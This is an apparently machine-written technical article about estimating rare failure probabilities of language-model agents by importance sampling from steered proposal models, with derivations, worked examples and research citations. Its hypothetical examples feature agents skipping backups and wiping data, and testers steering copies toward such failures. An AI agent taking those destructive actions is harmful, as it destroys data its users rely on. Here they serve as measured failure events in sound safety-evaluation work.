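# Importance sampling of language-model agent actions using steered proposal policies

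## Why rare agent failures are hard to count

Importance sampling is a statistical method that estimates the probability of a rare event by simulating an altered process in which the event happens often, then multiplying each occurrence by a factor that corrects for the alteration. Its older uses are in reliability engineering, finance, insurance and telecommunications. In 2026 several research groups applied it to language models, partly with AI agents in mind. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by issuing commands, reading the results and issuing more. Here the altered process is usually a copy of the model steered toward failure by a different prompt, changes to its internal activations or retraining. Statisticians call the altered process the proposal, and reinforcement-learning researchers call a rule for choosing actions a policy, so the steered copy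 is called a "steered proposal policy".

Such a method is needed because agents may be used at a far larger scale than they are tested. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a run that deletes a production database or sends an irreversible payment does its damage however unlikely it was. If a billion people ran agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure would happen many times, but a few thousand test runs would almost certainly never show it.

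### From tokens to trajectories

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, treat the whole thing as a random process, in which the probability of a complete output y, given a prompt x, is a product of next-token probabilities:

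p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

Operators can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the top token ("greedy" or "argmax" sampling), so the same prompt should always give the same answer. The same weights can have quite different failure rates at different temperatures, so the "target model" under test means the model together with its deployed prompt and sampling settings.

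Products of token probabilities shrink quickly. A thousand tokens with a probability of one half each give about 10⁻³⁰¹, close to the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can hold. So software stores each token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token after the preceding ones, and adds these instead of multiplying the probabilities. For the thousand tokens, the sum is about −693.

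An agent runs the model in a loop. The model generates some reasoning and then an action, such as a shell command or a request to an email service. A surrounding program executes the action and appends the result to the text, such as a directory listing, an error message or a web page. The model continues from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends or the run hits a limit. A trajectory is a complete run, including the model's reasoning, its actions and everything the environment returned. The model generates only part of a trajectory, which matters when calculating probabilities.

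To count failures, a tester needs a fixed yes-or-no test on trajectories, such as whether the agent issued a combination of tool calls that deleted important data. The failure event is the set of trajectories for which the answer is yes. The judge, which decides the answer, may be a script that checks whether the files still exist or another language model that reads the transcript. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a trained judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A different cut-off would have defined a different event with a different probability. For a fixed judge, task and environment, the failure probability μ is the chance that one run of the target model produces a trajectory in the failure event.

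### Why an example of failure is not enough

Much safety testing is red teaming, a search for inputs that make a model misbehave. The examples it finds show how a failure happens and give developers something to fix. But as Yang and colleagues note, finding an input that elicits a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

When a model samples at temperature 1, the softmax gives every token some positive probability. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, every string of commands, however destructive, has some chance of appearing. We therefore know before running any test that an agent with the necessary access could delete the database, and we learn almost nothing from confirming that such a failure is possible. It is more useful to know how likely the failure is. A company can use that probability to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, check whether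 a fix reduced it, or choose where to put human reviewers.

Car-safety engineers have reached the same view. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) objected to worst-case testing because it ignores how probable the worst case is. They argued that it can find a weakness in a control system but gives too little information about risk on the road and may compare two designs unfairly.

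Small samples can mislead in much the same way. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, none containing a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat safety training). With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

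Some of those hits could be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a false hit on about 63% of requests. An error rate that high would have pushed Olmo-3-7B's figure far above 17.9%, so the judge was probably more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but it may err more often on another model's prose.

### What counting costs

The obvious way to estimate μ is naive Monte Carlo: run the target model N times, count the failures and divide by N. Each run is a coin flip that comes up "failure" with probability μ, and a flip of that kind has variance μ(1 − μ). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N. What matters for a rare event is the error relative to μ itself, so take the square root and divide by μ:

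relative standard error = √((1 − μ) / (Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ)

Nμ is the expected number of failures in the test. A 10% standard error therefore takes about 100 observed failures, whatever μ is, but a smaller μ means that more runs are needed to observe them. Biondini (2015), in *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, gives the example of a one-in-a-million event, which needs 10⁸ samples for 10% precision. If each sample is a one-minute agent run, that is 190 years of running time. Because the 10% is one standard error, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% takes nearly four times as many runs.

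Most test campaigns on rare failures end with no failures. The estimate is then zero, which is almost surely wrong, but the clean runs still give an upper limit on the true failure probability. If that probability is μ, then N clean runs have probability (1 − μ)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for μ gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N for large N. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived the exact limit for small drug trials and warned against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came through unharmed. An agent with 10,000 clean runs might still have a failure probability of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day at a million runs a day.

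| Failure probability | Runs for a 10% standard error | Clean runs needed to show the probability is lower (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁴ | 300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁶ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 3 billion |

The clean-run column is cheaper, but it yields only a ceiling, and only if no failure turns up.

### The loaded die

Rolling eight sixes in a row with a fair die is about as rare as the agent failures in question. The probability is (1/6)⁸, or 1 in 1,679,616. By the formula above, measuring this probability to 10% takes about 168 million sets of eight rolls.

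If the die is loaded so that a six comes up half the time and each other face one time in ten, eight sixes appear once in every 256 sets. Each six is three times as likely as on a fair die, so each success should count as (1/3)⁸, or 1/6,561, instead of 1. The weighted probability is 1/256 × 1/6,561 = 1/1,679,616, which is exactly the fair die's probability. About 25,600 sets now give the same 10% precision, fewer by a factor of 6,561 than with the fair die.

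The correction factor, called the importance weight, is the probability of the outcome under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. For an agent, the outcome is the text the model generated during a run. The weight is the probability of that text under the target model divided by its probability under the steered model, also called the proposal model.

In this example every success has the same weight, which is unusually convenient. If the event were "at least seven sixes in eight rolls" instead, a set with one other face in it would weigh 5/6,561, five times as much as a set of eight sixes, because the loaded die shows each of the other faces less often than a fair die does. A die loaded to show only sixes would give a much worse estimate. Every set would be a success with the same weight, so the estimate would be 1 in 1,679,616 each time, with no visible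 error. It would be 41 times too small, because the event contains 41 sequences that are equally likely under the fair die, and the over-loaded die produces only one of them.

Raising the failure rate in a simulation does not always improve the estimate. Biondini gives the example of getting at least 85 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, which has a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would need more than 10¹⁴ samples to estimate this with 10% precision, while simulation with a suitably biased coin needs a few hundred. The best bias is 85% heads, because the most likely way to get at least 85 heads with a fair coin is to get exactly 85. A badly chosen bias can make the estimate less accurate than plain simulation would.

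Engineers used importance sampling to test autonomous vehicles and aircraft systems before anyone applied it to language models. Zhao and colleagues took 403,581 recorded lane changes, fitted a statistical model to how human drivers cut in, and skewed it toward short gaps and fast closing speeds. After reweighting, 1,000 simulated miles were equivalent to roughly 2 to 20 million real ones. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a whole self-driving system, including its neural-network perception, in simulated motorway traffic. They reported a gain of 2 to 20 times over naive Monte Carlo. The two figures describe different events, so they are only loosely comparable, but O'Kelly and colleagues had far more random quantities to skew at once. Language models have even more.

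The survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes simulations that oversample encounters likely to end in a near mid-air collision and then reweight the results. Lipkis and Agogino at NASA proposed learning the altered environment automatically in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. They did so partly because hand-picked scenarios reflect the experts' biases.

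### Rare inputs and rare outputs

In those vehicle studies, the engineers changed the traffic but not the car's driving system, which responded to unusual situations as it always would. Language models can fail this way too. At temperature 0, a model is a fixed function from prompts to answers, so the only randomness is in which prompt it receives.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate how often a model outputs a particular rare token. They fed random strings of tokens to small transformers of one, two and four layers, at temperature 0. They first ran 2³² random inputs to measure the true frequencies, then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was allowed only 2¹⁶ model calls, usually too few for naive sampling to produce the target token even once. Importance sampling,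 which here meant searching for inputs that produce the token and reweighting them, gave the most accurate estimates. Activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it into the tail, was less accurate but still better than naive sampling.

Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because it can work when nobody can find a single failing input. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), conceded in its summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, that the behaviours people really worry about involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world. Research on the single-token problem has continued. For instance, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a new way of scoring such estimates.

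An agent that runs at a temperature above zero can also fail on rare occasions with ordinary inputs, because it samples its outputs randomly. If it runs the same task a million times, one run may end in a deleted database. The failure probability μ measures this risk for a fixed input, including any randomness in what the tools return.

Wu and Hilton used a simple input distribution that they defined themselves, one token position at a time. For rare outputs, the distribution to alter is the language model itself, which has a new set of probabilities after every possible prefix. The natural way to alter it is to make another language model. Angell and colleagues did this by steering activations, and Yang and colleagues by training the weights. Other methods need no proposal model. Dorman and colleagues repeatedly cut off part of one completion and generate it again. Liu, Didier and colleagues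 (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but shift effort toward partial outputs that look likely to end in the rare event.

A value of μ holds for one task, while the risk of a deployment is an average over all the tasks users bring. The value may not apply even to a very similar task. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

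## The importance weight of a complete agent run

In the loaded-die example, the tester knew the probability of every outcome. An agent run also includes directory listings, web pages and user messages, and nobody knows how probable those were. The tester can still compute the importance weight exactly, because the unknown probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancel.

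### Why the environment's probabilities cancel

Divide the run into turns. In turn k the model writes some text aₖ, which contains its reasoning and its action, and the environment returns a response oₖ. Let hₖ stand for the visible history before that turn, meaning the task and all earlier text from both sides. The target writes aₖ with probability p(aₖ | hₖ), the product of its token probabilities. The environment then returns oₖ with some unknown probability e(oₖ | hₖ, aₖ). The probability of a whole trajectory τ with K turns is

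P(τ) = p(a₁ | h₁) × e(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × … × p(a_K | h_K) × e(o_K | h_K, a_K)

If the proposal model works with the same tools, only the model's own factors change:

Q(τ) = q(a₁ | h₁) × e(o₁ | h₁, a₁) × … × q(a_K | h_K) × e(o_K | h_K, a_K)

Here q includes whatever steers the proposal, such as a hidden prompt. When we divide P by Q, every e appears once above the line and once below it, which leaves

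w(τ) = P(τ) / Q(τ) = [p(a₁ | h₁) / q(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [p(a_K | h_K) / q(a_K | h_K)]

Each aₖ is a string of tokens, so the weight is a product of one ratio per generated token. Text returned by a tool contributes no ratio, although both models take it as input and it affects the probabilities of later tokens. Working out which logged tokens the model generated takes some care. The tester runs the proposal, then passes the finished transcript through the target and records the probabilities it assigns to the same tokens. The target generates nothing and calls no tools. The tester then sums the differences in log-probability and takes the exponential of the total.

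Reinforcement-learning researchers have long used this ratio for "off-policy evaluation", which means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy collected. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, credits the idea to work published in 2000. Researchers usually wanted to reuse old data or to evaluate a policy that was impractical to run. According to Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search*, the field generally assumed that running the policy being evaluated was more accurate whenever it was feasible. But Peshkin and Mukherjee, in *Bounds on sample size for policy evaluation in Markov environments*, had already described an exception in which a policy spends almost all its time in histories with zero reward, so running it wastes samples. The same is true of an agent that rarely fails,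 if failure is treated as the reward.

Peshkin and Mukherjee also showed that the cancellation still holds when the environment has hidden state, such as a disk that is about to break. They split the probability of a history into an environment part, which the agent can only sample, and an agent part, which it can compute. The hidden states belong to the environment part, which is identical for any two policies that act only on what the agent observes.

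The same algebra works when the tester alters the surroundings instead of the system under test, as in the vehicle studies. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) skews the distribution of random disturbances, such as pushes on a balancing pendulum. The controller's probabilities then cancel, and the weight contains only the probabilities of the disturbances.

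### A worked example

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server and should back up the data first. The target skips the backup with probability 0.01, and if it does, it deletes the data with probability 0.002. The failure event is doing both, so μ = 0.01 × 0.002 = 2 × 10⁻⁵. A steered proposal skips the backup with probability 0.5 and then deletes the data with probability 0.4. Assume both models are equally likely to write all the other text in the run, so that its ratios equal 1.

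| What the agent does | Target's probability | Proposal's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the backup | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 |
| Skips it but deletes nothing | 0.00998 | 0.3 | 0.033 |
| Skips it and deletes the data | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

The weight of a failure is (0.01/0.5) × (0.002/0.4) = 0.02 × 0.005 = 10⁻⁴. In 1,000 runs the proposal fails about 200 times. If it fails 212 times, the estimated failure probability is 212 × 10⁻⁴ / 1,000 = 2.12 × 10⁻⁵. All failures have the same weight, so only their number is random, and the relative standard error is √(0.8 / (1,000 × 0.2)), or about 6%. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 12.5 million runs to reach the same relative standard error. With 1,000 runs it has a 2% chance of producing at least one failure.

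The weights can also be used to check the calculation. They should average 1 across all the proposal's runs, including the harmless ones, whenever the proposal can produce everything the target can. Here they do, up to rounding: 0.5 × 1.98 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.0001 = 1.

Now suppose the delete command returns a permissions error one time in ten. The target's failure probability falls to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and the proposal's falls to 18%, but each failure still has a weight of 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is still correct. The tester doesn't need to know how common the error is, because a delete command is equally likely to hit it under either policy.

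The savings are smaller with real models than in this example. Steering changes the probabilities of thousands of incidental tokens, so failures no longer all have the same weight.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let F(τ) be 1 if the judge calls the trajectory a failure and 0 if not. The tester runs the proposal N times and computes

μ̂ = [w(τ₁)F(τ₁) + … + w(τ_N)F(τ_N)] / N

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many imagined repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. To find the expected value of one term, multiply each trajectory's contribution by its probability under the proposal and sum over the trajectories the proposal can produce:

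E[wF] = Σ Q(τ) × [P(τ) / Q(τ)] × F(τ) = Σ P(τ) × F(τ)

The last sum is the target's total probability of failing, provided that it includes every failure the target can produce. The proof therefore requires coverage, which means that the proposal must give positive probability to each of those failures. Angell and colleagues state a stricter condition, that the proposal must be able to produce any output the target can. Yang and colleagues and Delecki and colleagues require this only of failures, which is enough for the proof because F is zero everywhere else. If the proposal cannot produce some of the failures, the estimate omits their probability, as in the example of the die that showed only sixes.

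The proof also requires the environment to respond to the same visible history in the same way, whichever model produced it. Otherwise the token ratios don't equal P(τ)/Q(τ). The F in the sum must also be the F that defines μ, so the same judge must apply the same test to both models' runs. The judge may be a language model that gives random verdicts. F(τ) is then the probability that its verdict is "failure", and the proof still holds.

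The proof holds even if the runs are not independent, because each run's weighted result has expected value μ as long as the run follows Q, and so does the average. Independence matters when the tester calculates the margin of error. An unbiased estimate can still be far from μ, because a few enormous weights can dominate the average.

### When the premises break

Coverage is a property of the proposal, but the other two premises depend on how the tester sets up the runs. Ordinary agent software can violate them without raising an error.

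Some agent frameworks pass the whole conversation, including the system prompt, to a safety filter that approves or blocks each command. If a hidden prompt tells the proposal to be careless with data, the filter may block commands that it would approve from the target. In the backup example, suppose the filter blocks nine in ten of the proposal's deletions because of the hidden prompt, but would block none of the target's. The proposal then fails in 2% of runs instead of 20%. Each failure still gets a weight of 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low. The correct weight would include the ratio of the filter's probabilities under the target and the proposal, which the tester usually doesn't have.

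A tool that logs the prompt does no harm unless something in the run reads the log. If the agent lists a directory and opens the log file, it sees text that the target's environment would never have returned. The true weight of that run is zero, but the token ratios give it a positive weight. The prompt should also be hidden from the judge, because a judge that reads "be careless with data" at the top of a transcript may be quicker to call the run a failure. The simplest remedy is to add the hidden prompt only when the model computes its next token, and keep it out of the record that tools and judges receive. Proposals made by steering activations or changing the model's weights don't have this problem, because they have no hidden prompt to leak.

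Computing resources are also part of the environment. Anthropic found that on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, some agents took an approach that worked under generous resource limits, but under tight limits the sandbox ran out of memory during installation, before the agent had written any solution code. Other models defaulted to a leaner approach. If a tester runs the proposal on a smaller machine than the target would use, identical commands may therefore produce different responses. A steered copy that generates text more slowly could also hit time-outs that the target would avoid.

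**Simulated users.** Testing a customer-service agent often takes a second language model to play the customer, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes. Angell and colleagues give a formula for this case as future work but did not test it. With cₜ for the user's messages and xₜ for the model's, they write μ as the expected value, over the proposal's runs, of

[p(x₁ | c₁) / q(x₁ | c₁)] × … × [p(xₙ | c₁, x₁, …, cₙ) / q(xₙ | c₁, x₁, …, cₙ)] × h(x₁…xₙ; c₁…cₙ)

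where h is the judge's verdict. The simulator generates every user message after the first, but its probabilities appear nowhere in the formula, because they have cancelled like any other environment term. The simulator may even have a secret persona, so long as it draws that persona in the same way whichever model it is talking to and never sees the proposal's prompt. The first message comes from a distribution of real queries, so this version of μ averages over tasks. It is still a failure probability with simulated customers. If real customers would hang up where the simulated ones keep arguing, the weights do nothing to correct for it.

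**Websites that change.** Anthropic also observes that the right answers for research agents shift because the reference material keeps changing. If a site changes halfway through a test for reasons unrelated to the agent, each run still gives an unbiased estimate for the version it used, and the average estimates the target's average failure probability over those versions. This becomes misleading when someone compares a proposal tested in March with naive runs of the target from January, or treats the result as a forecast for next year's site. A frozen copy of the site fixes the comparison between dates, but it needs to include pages that only the proposal would open, which a recording of the target's past visits will probably lack.

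One run can also change the environment for later runs. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a case that Anthropic found with BrowseComp, a test of web research. Some commercial sites automatically turn search queries into permanent public pages, so agents left traces of their guesses on the web that later agents could come across. A steered agent would leave different traces from the target's, so its second run would take place in an environment that the target would not have created. The weight of the second run does not correct for what happened in the first.

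This problem does not arise if the environment resets completely between runs. When several agents work side by side and a reset would defeat the purpose of the test, the tester can steer one agent and leave the others as they would be in deployment. The others then count as part of the environment, and their probabilities cancel in the weight. Steering all the agents is also valid, but the weight must then include every agent's token ratios, which makes it vary far more.

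A less obvious error arises when the proposal policy uses information that the tester leaves out of the calculation. In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019) give the example of a doctor who tends to prescribe a drug to wealthier patients, who do better whatever they take. An analyst who cannot see patients' wealth will overestimate the drug's benefit. They also construct a small example where the error of importance sampling can be arbitrarily large. In a typical run of their medical simulation, with ten million trajectories of four steps each, the bias grew as the hidden factor had more influence.

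Suppose an agent runs on a server with two disks, one of which, chosen at random for each run, holds the live data. The target's prompt doesn't identify the live disk, and the target wipes each disk with probability 0.001, so it destroys the live data with probability 0.001. To get more failures, the tester names the live disk in the proposal's prompt, and the proposal wipes that disk half the time and never wipes the other. If the tester computes the proposal's probabilities with this hint included, the weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, which is correct. If the tester instead estimates them from the visible transcripts, pooled over all runs, the proposal seems to wipe any given disk only a quarter of the time. The weight then becomes 0.004, and the estimate is double the true value.

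The analyst could not get the doctor's exact probabilities, but a tester who runs the proposal model can get that model's exact probabilities. The tester must compute each model's probabilities from the full text in its context, which includes the hint for the proposal but not for the target.

### Hidden reasoning stays in the ratio

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they act, and the judge may never look at it. It is tempting to compute the weight from the actions alone. Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models either, but they give the formula. If the output consists of reasoning r followed by an answer a, μ is the expected value over the proposal's runs of

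[p(r, a | c) / q(r, a | c)] × h(a; c)

The judge h takes only the answer a as input, but the ratio covers both the reasoning r and the answer. By the product rule, the ratio equals [p(r | c) / q(r | c)] × [p(a | c, r) / q(a | c, r)]. Dropping the first factor assumes that the target was as likely as the proposal to produce the reasoning.

In the backup example, suppose the model decides to skip the backup entirely in its reasoning, and the deletion is the only visible action. The action's ratio alone is 0.002/0.4 = 0.005. With that weight the estimate is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, which is fifty times too high. The error could easily be larger, because once a model has written "I will now wipe the disk" in its reasoning, the target and the proposal may be almost equally likely to issue the command. The action's ratio is then close to 1, and the weighted estimate is roughly the proposal's raw failure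 rate.

A weight that leaves out the reasoning is still correct if it compares the action's total probability under each model, summed over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it. Such a weight would usually vary less than one that includes the reasoning, but a tester has no practical way to compute the sums.

In off-policy evaluation, a reward earned at one step does not depend on what happens later, and *Reinforcement Learning* describes a "per-decision" estimator that uses this fact to reduce variance. For a failure probability, the weight only needs to include ratios up to the token where the verdict becomes final. If an agent deletes a database at token 4,000 and then writes a 2,000-token report about it, only the first 4,000 ratios matter. This works only if nothing later can change the verdict. If restoring the data would turn the run back into a success, the weight must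 include the later ratios too.

### The ideal proposal

Some proposals give more precise estimates than others, and in principle there is a perfect one. For the estimate to have no random error at all, every run must contribute the same number w(τ)F(τ). Since the estimator is unbiased, that number has to be μ. It is above zero, so every run must be a failure, and each failure must have P(τ)/Q(τ) = μ. Rearranging gives

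Q*(τ) = P(τ) × F(τ) / μ

This is the target's distribution restricted to failures and rescaled to sum to one. Each failure becomes 1/μ times as likely as before, so the proportions between different kinds of failure stay the same. Hanna and colleagues observe of the same construction that a single run would then give the exact value of μ.

We can also build Q* one token at a time. Let g(s) be the probability that the target will eventually fail, given that it has written s so far. The ideal proposal picks the next token y with probability

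q*(y | s) = p(y | s) × g(s followed by y) / g(s)

The zero-variance proposal favours each token in proportion to how much that token raises the chance of eventual failure. This reweighting is Doob's h-transform, and *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) uses it to derive the zero-variance property for random processes in general.

Suppose the backup example has a second way to fail. The target makes the backup 99% of the time, and after doing so it wipes both the data and the backup with probability 10⁻⁵. This adds 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ to μ, for a total of 2.99 × 10⁻⁵. The ideal proposal skips the backup with probability 0.01 × 0.002 / (2.99 × 10⁻⁵), or 67%, makes it in the other 33% of runs, and always goes on to destroy the data. Both kinds of run have weight 2.99 × 10⁻⁵. A proposal that always skipped the backup and then destroyed the data would fail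 just as often, but its estimate would omit the third of μ that comes from runs where the backup is made.

But g is as hard to compute as μ. Before the first token, g equals μ. At every later point, it is a sum over all possible continuations, and Yang and colleagues calculate that GPT-2 Small has about 10⁴⁷ of those for an output of only ten tokens. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) notes that the distribution with the least variance necessarily depends on the quantity being estimated, and concludes that direct sampling from it is not feasible. One crude way to sample from Q* is to run the target and keep only the failures. But at μ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, each failure takes about 50,000 runs to obtain, and its weight is μ, which is still unknown.

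Even with exact values of g, a tester may be unable to sample agent runs from Q*, because restricting the distribution to failures changes the environment's probabilities as well as the model's. If the delete command hits a permissions error one time in ten, Q* contains only runs without the error, but steering the model cannot make the error less frequent. Hanna and colleagues had to assume a deterministic environment to show that a zero-variance policy exists. In the original one-route example with the permissions error, the best proposal always skips the backup and always tries to delete the data. One run in ten still ends harmlessly, which leaves a relative error of about 1% after 1,000 runs.

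## Why the weights become unstable in long runs

Steering a real model shifts the probabilities of incidental word choices. Each affected choice multiplies the weight by a slightly random factor, and these factors compound over a long run. The estimate stays unbiased, but it can become less accurate than naive Monte Carlo, often with no sign of this in the observed weights.

### Scarce failures and unequal weights

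Let r be the probability that the proposal fails. The estimate averages N independent values of w(τ)F(τ), each with mean μ, so

Var(μ̂) = (E[w²F] − μ²) / N

Harmless runs add nothing to E[w²F]. Failures make up a share r of the runs, and their weights average μ/r, since r times that average has to equal μ. Now let χ² stand for the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. The mean squared weight among failures is then (μ/r)² × (1 + χ²). Multiplying by r gives E[w²F] = μ²(1 + χ²)/r, and the relative variance is

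Var(μ̂) / μ² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Yang and colleagues derive this split and call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. Event scarcity is the naive Monte Carlo formula with r in place of μ. It reflects chance variation in how many runs fail, and it is zero if every run fails. Weight dispersion reflects how unequal the failures' weights are. Its χ² is a chi-square divergence, the average of (Q*(τ)/Q_F(τ) − 1)² over the proposal's failures, where Q* is the ideal proposal and Q_F is the actual proposal restricted to its failures. The divergence is zero when the proposal produces each kind of failure in the same proportion as the target does.

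For the event "at least seven sixes in eight rolls", a die that shows a six half the time produces the event in 9 sets of rolls out of 256. Its event scarcity is 27.4 and its weight dispersion is 2.2. A die that shows a six 99.99% of the time produces the event almost always, so its event scarcity is nearly zero. But 40 of the event's 41 sequences include a roll that isn't a six, and this die produces one of those only about once in 1,250 sets. Its weight dispersion is about 1,190, so it needs 40 times as many sets as the first die for the same precision.

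For naive Monte Carlo, the bracketed expression equals 1/μ − 1. Steering therefore reduces the variance only if 1 + χ² is less than r/μ, the factor by which steering raises the failure rate.

### How dispersion multiplies with length

At a single token, the ratio p/q averages 1 over the proposal's choices, and its square averages 1 + c, where c is the chi-square divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. If the ratios at different positions are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages. After T tokens,

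E[w²] = (1 + c)^T

A proposal that chooses between two words 55–45 where the target would choose 50–50 has a small divergence of 0.01. If this happens at every token, the second moment of the weight is about 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 4 × 10⁸ after 2,000.

The weights can become unstable even though tokens in real text depend on one another. Given the text so far, the next token multiplies the expected squared weight by 1 + c. If c is at least 0.01 after every possible prefix, the expected squared weight after T tokens is at least 1.01^T.

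Suppose the backup agent makes these 55–45 choices in incidental wording that is unrelated to whether it deletes the data. Among failures, 1 + χ² then grows as 1.01^T. Steering raised the failure rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.2, a factor of 10,000, and 1.01^T passes 10,000 at about 926 tokens. Beyond that length, which a single chain of reasoning can easily exceed, the steered estimate has a larger variance than naive Monte Carlo. Confining steering to a few steps limits this growth, because a token to which both models give the same probability multiplies the weight by exactly 1.

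Reinforcement learning uses the same ratio when a language model learns from text that an older or different copy of the model wrote. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the whole-sequence weight as usually unusable because of its numerical range and variance. *VESPO* (2026) likewise calls plain importance sampling impractical because the variance grows exponentially with sequence length.

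Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, where they used one model with two different prompts. The model answered a question, read a critique and answered again, and they wanted it to learn to give the second answer straight away. The weight of a second answer is its probability given only the question, divided by its probability given the question, the first attempt and the critique. They warn that even a moderate shift between these two distributions can produce heavy-tailed weights, because the shift compounds across tokens. They got better training results by dropping the weights altogether. This is tolerable in training, where a biased update can still improve the model, but an unweighted failure estimate measures the failure rate of the proposal policy instead of the target policy.

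### How many runs are enough

Variance can overstate the number of runs a tester needs, because much of it may come from runs too rare to appear in any realistic test. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, based their answer on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. The KL divergence of one distribution from another is the average log-ratio of their probabilities. For a rare event, the relevant one is

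L = the average of log[Q*(τ)/Q(τ)] over the target's failures

Their theorem has two halves. With N = e^(L+t) runs,

E|μ̂/μ − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 × √Pr(log[Q*/Q] > L + t/2)

and with N = e^(L−t) runs, for any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr(μ̂ ≥ (1 − δ)μ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + Pr(log[Q*/Q] ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

The probabilities on the right are for failures drawn from the target. If t is large compared with the spread of the log-ratio, both right-hand sides are small, so the estimate is accurate with e^(L+t) runs and almost certainly too low with e^(L−t). The required number of runs is therefore roughly e^L. For naive Monte Carlo, Q*/Q equals 1/μ for every failure, so the theorem gives the familiar requirement of roughly 1/μ runs.

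Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, use an identity that splits L much as the variance splits: L = log(1/r) + KL(Q*‖Q_F). The required number of runs is therefore about (1/r) × e^KL, where the variance formula has (1/r) × (1 + χ²). By Jensen's inequality, e^KL is never larger than 1 + χ². For the two-word choices it is exactly the square root:

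| Incidental tokens | Second moment of the weight (1 + χ²) | e^KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 145 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 145 |
| 2,000 | 4.4 × 10⁸ | 21,000 |
| 5,000 | 4 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |

Under the KL criterion, steering in the backup example is no longer worthwhile after about 1,850 tokens, instead of 926. The growth is still exponential, but at half the rate.

The figure of e^L runs is only approximate, and the error can be large. At 2,000 tokens the log-weight has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of nearly 90 in the number of runs. Beh and colleagues found that, as problems get harder, the estimate converges if and only if N outgrows the ratio Q*/Q of a failure drawn at random from the target. When the log-ratios have a bell-shaped distribution, e^L runs are too few. In the two-word example, the average weight after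 21,000 runs would usually be below half its true value of 1, and raising it to about nine-tenths takes more than 100 million runs.

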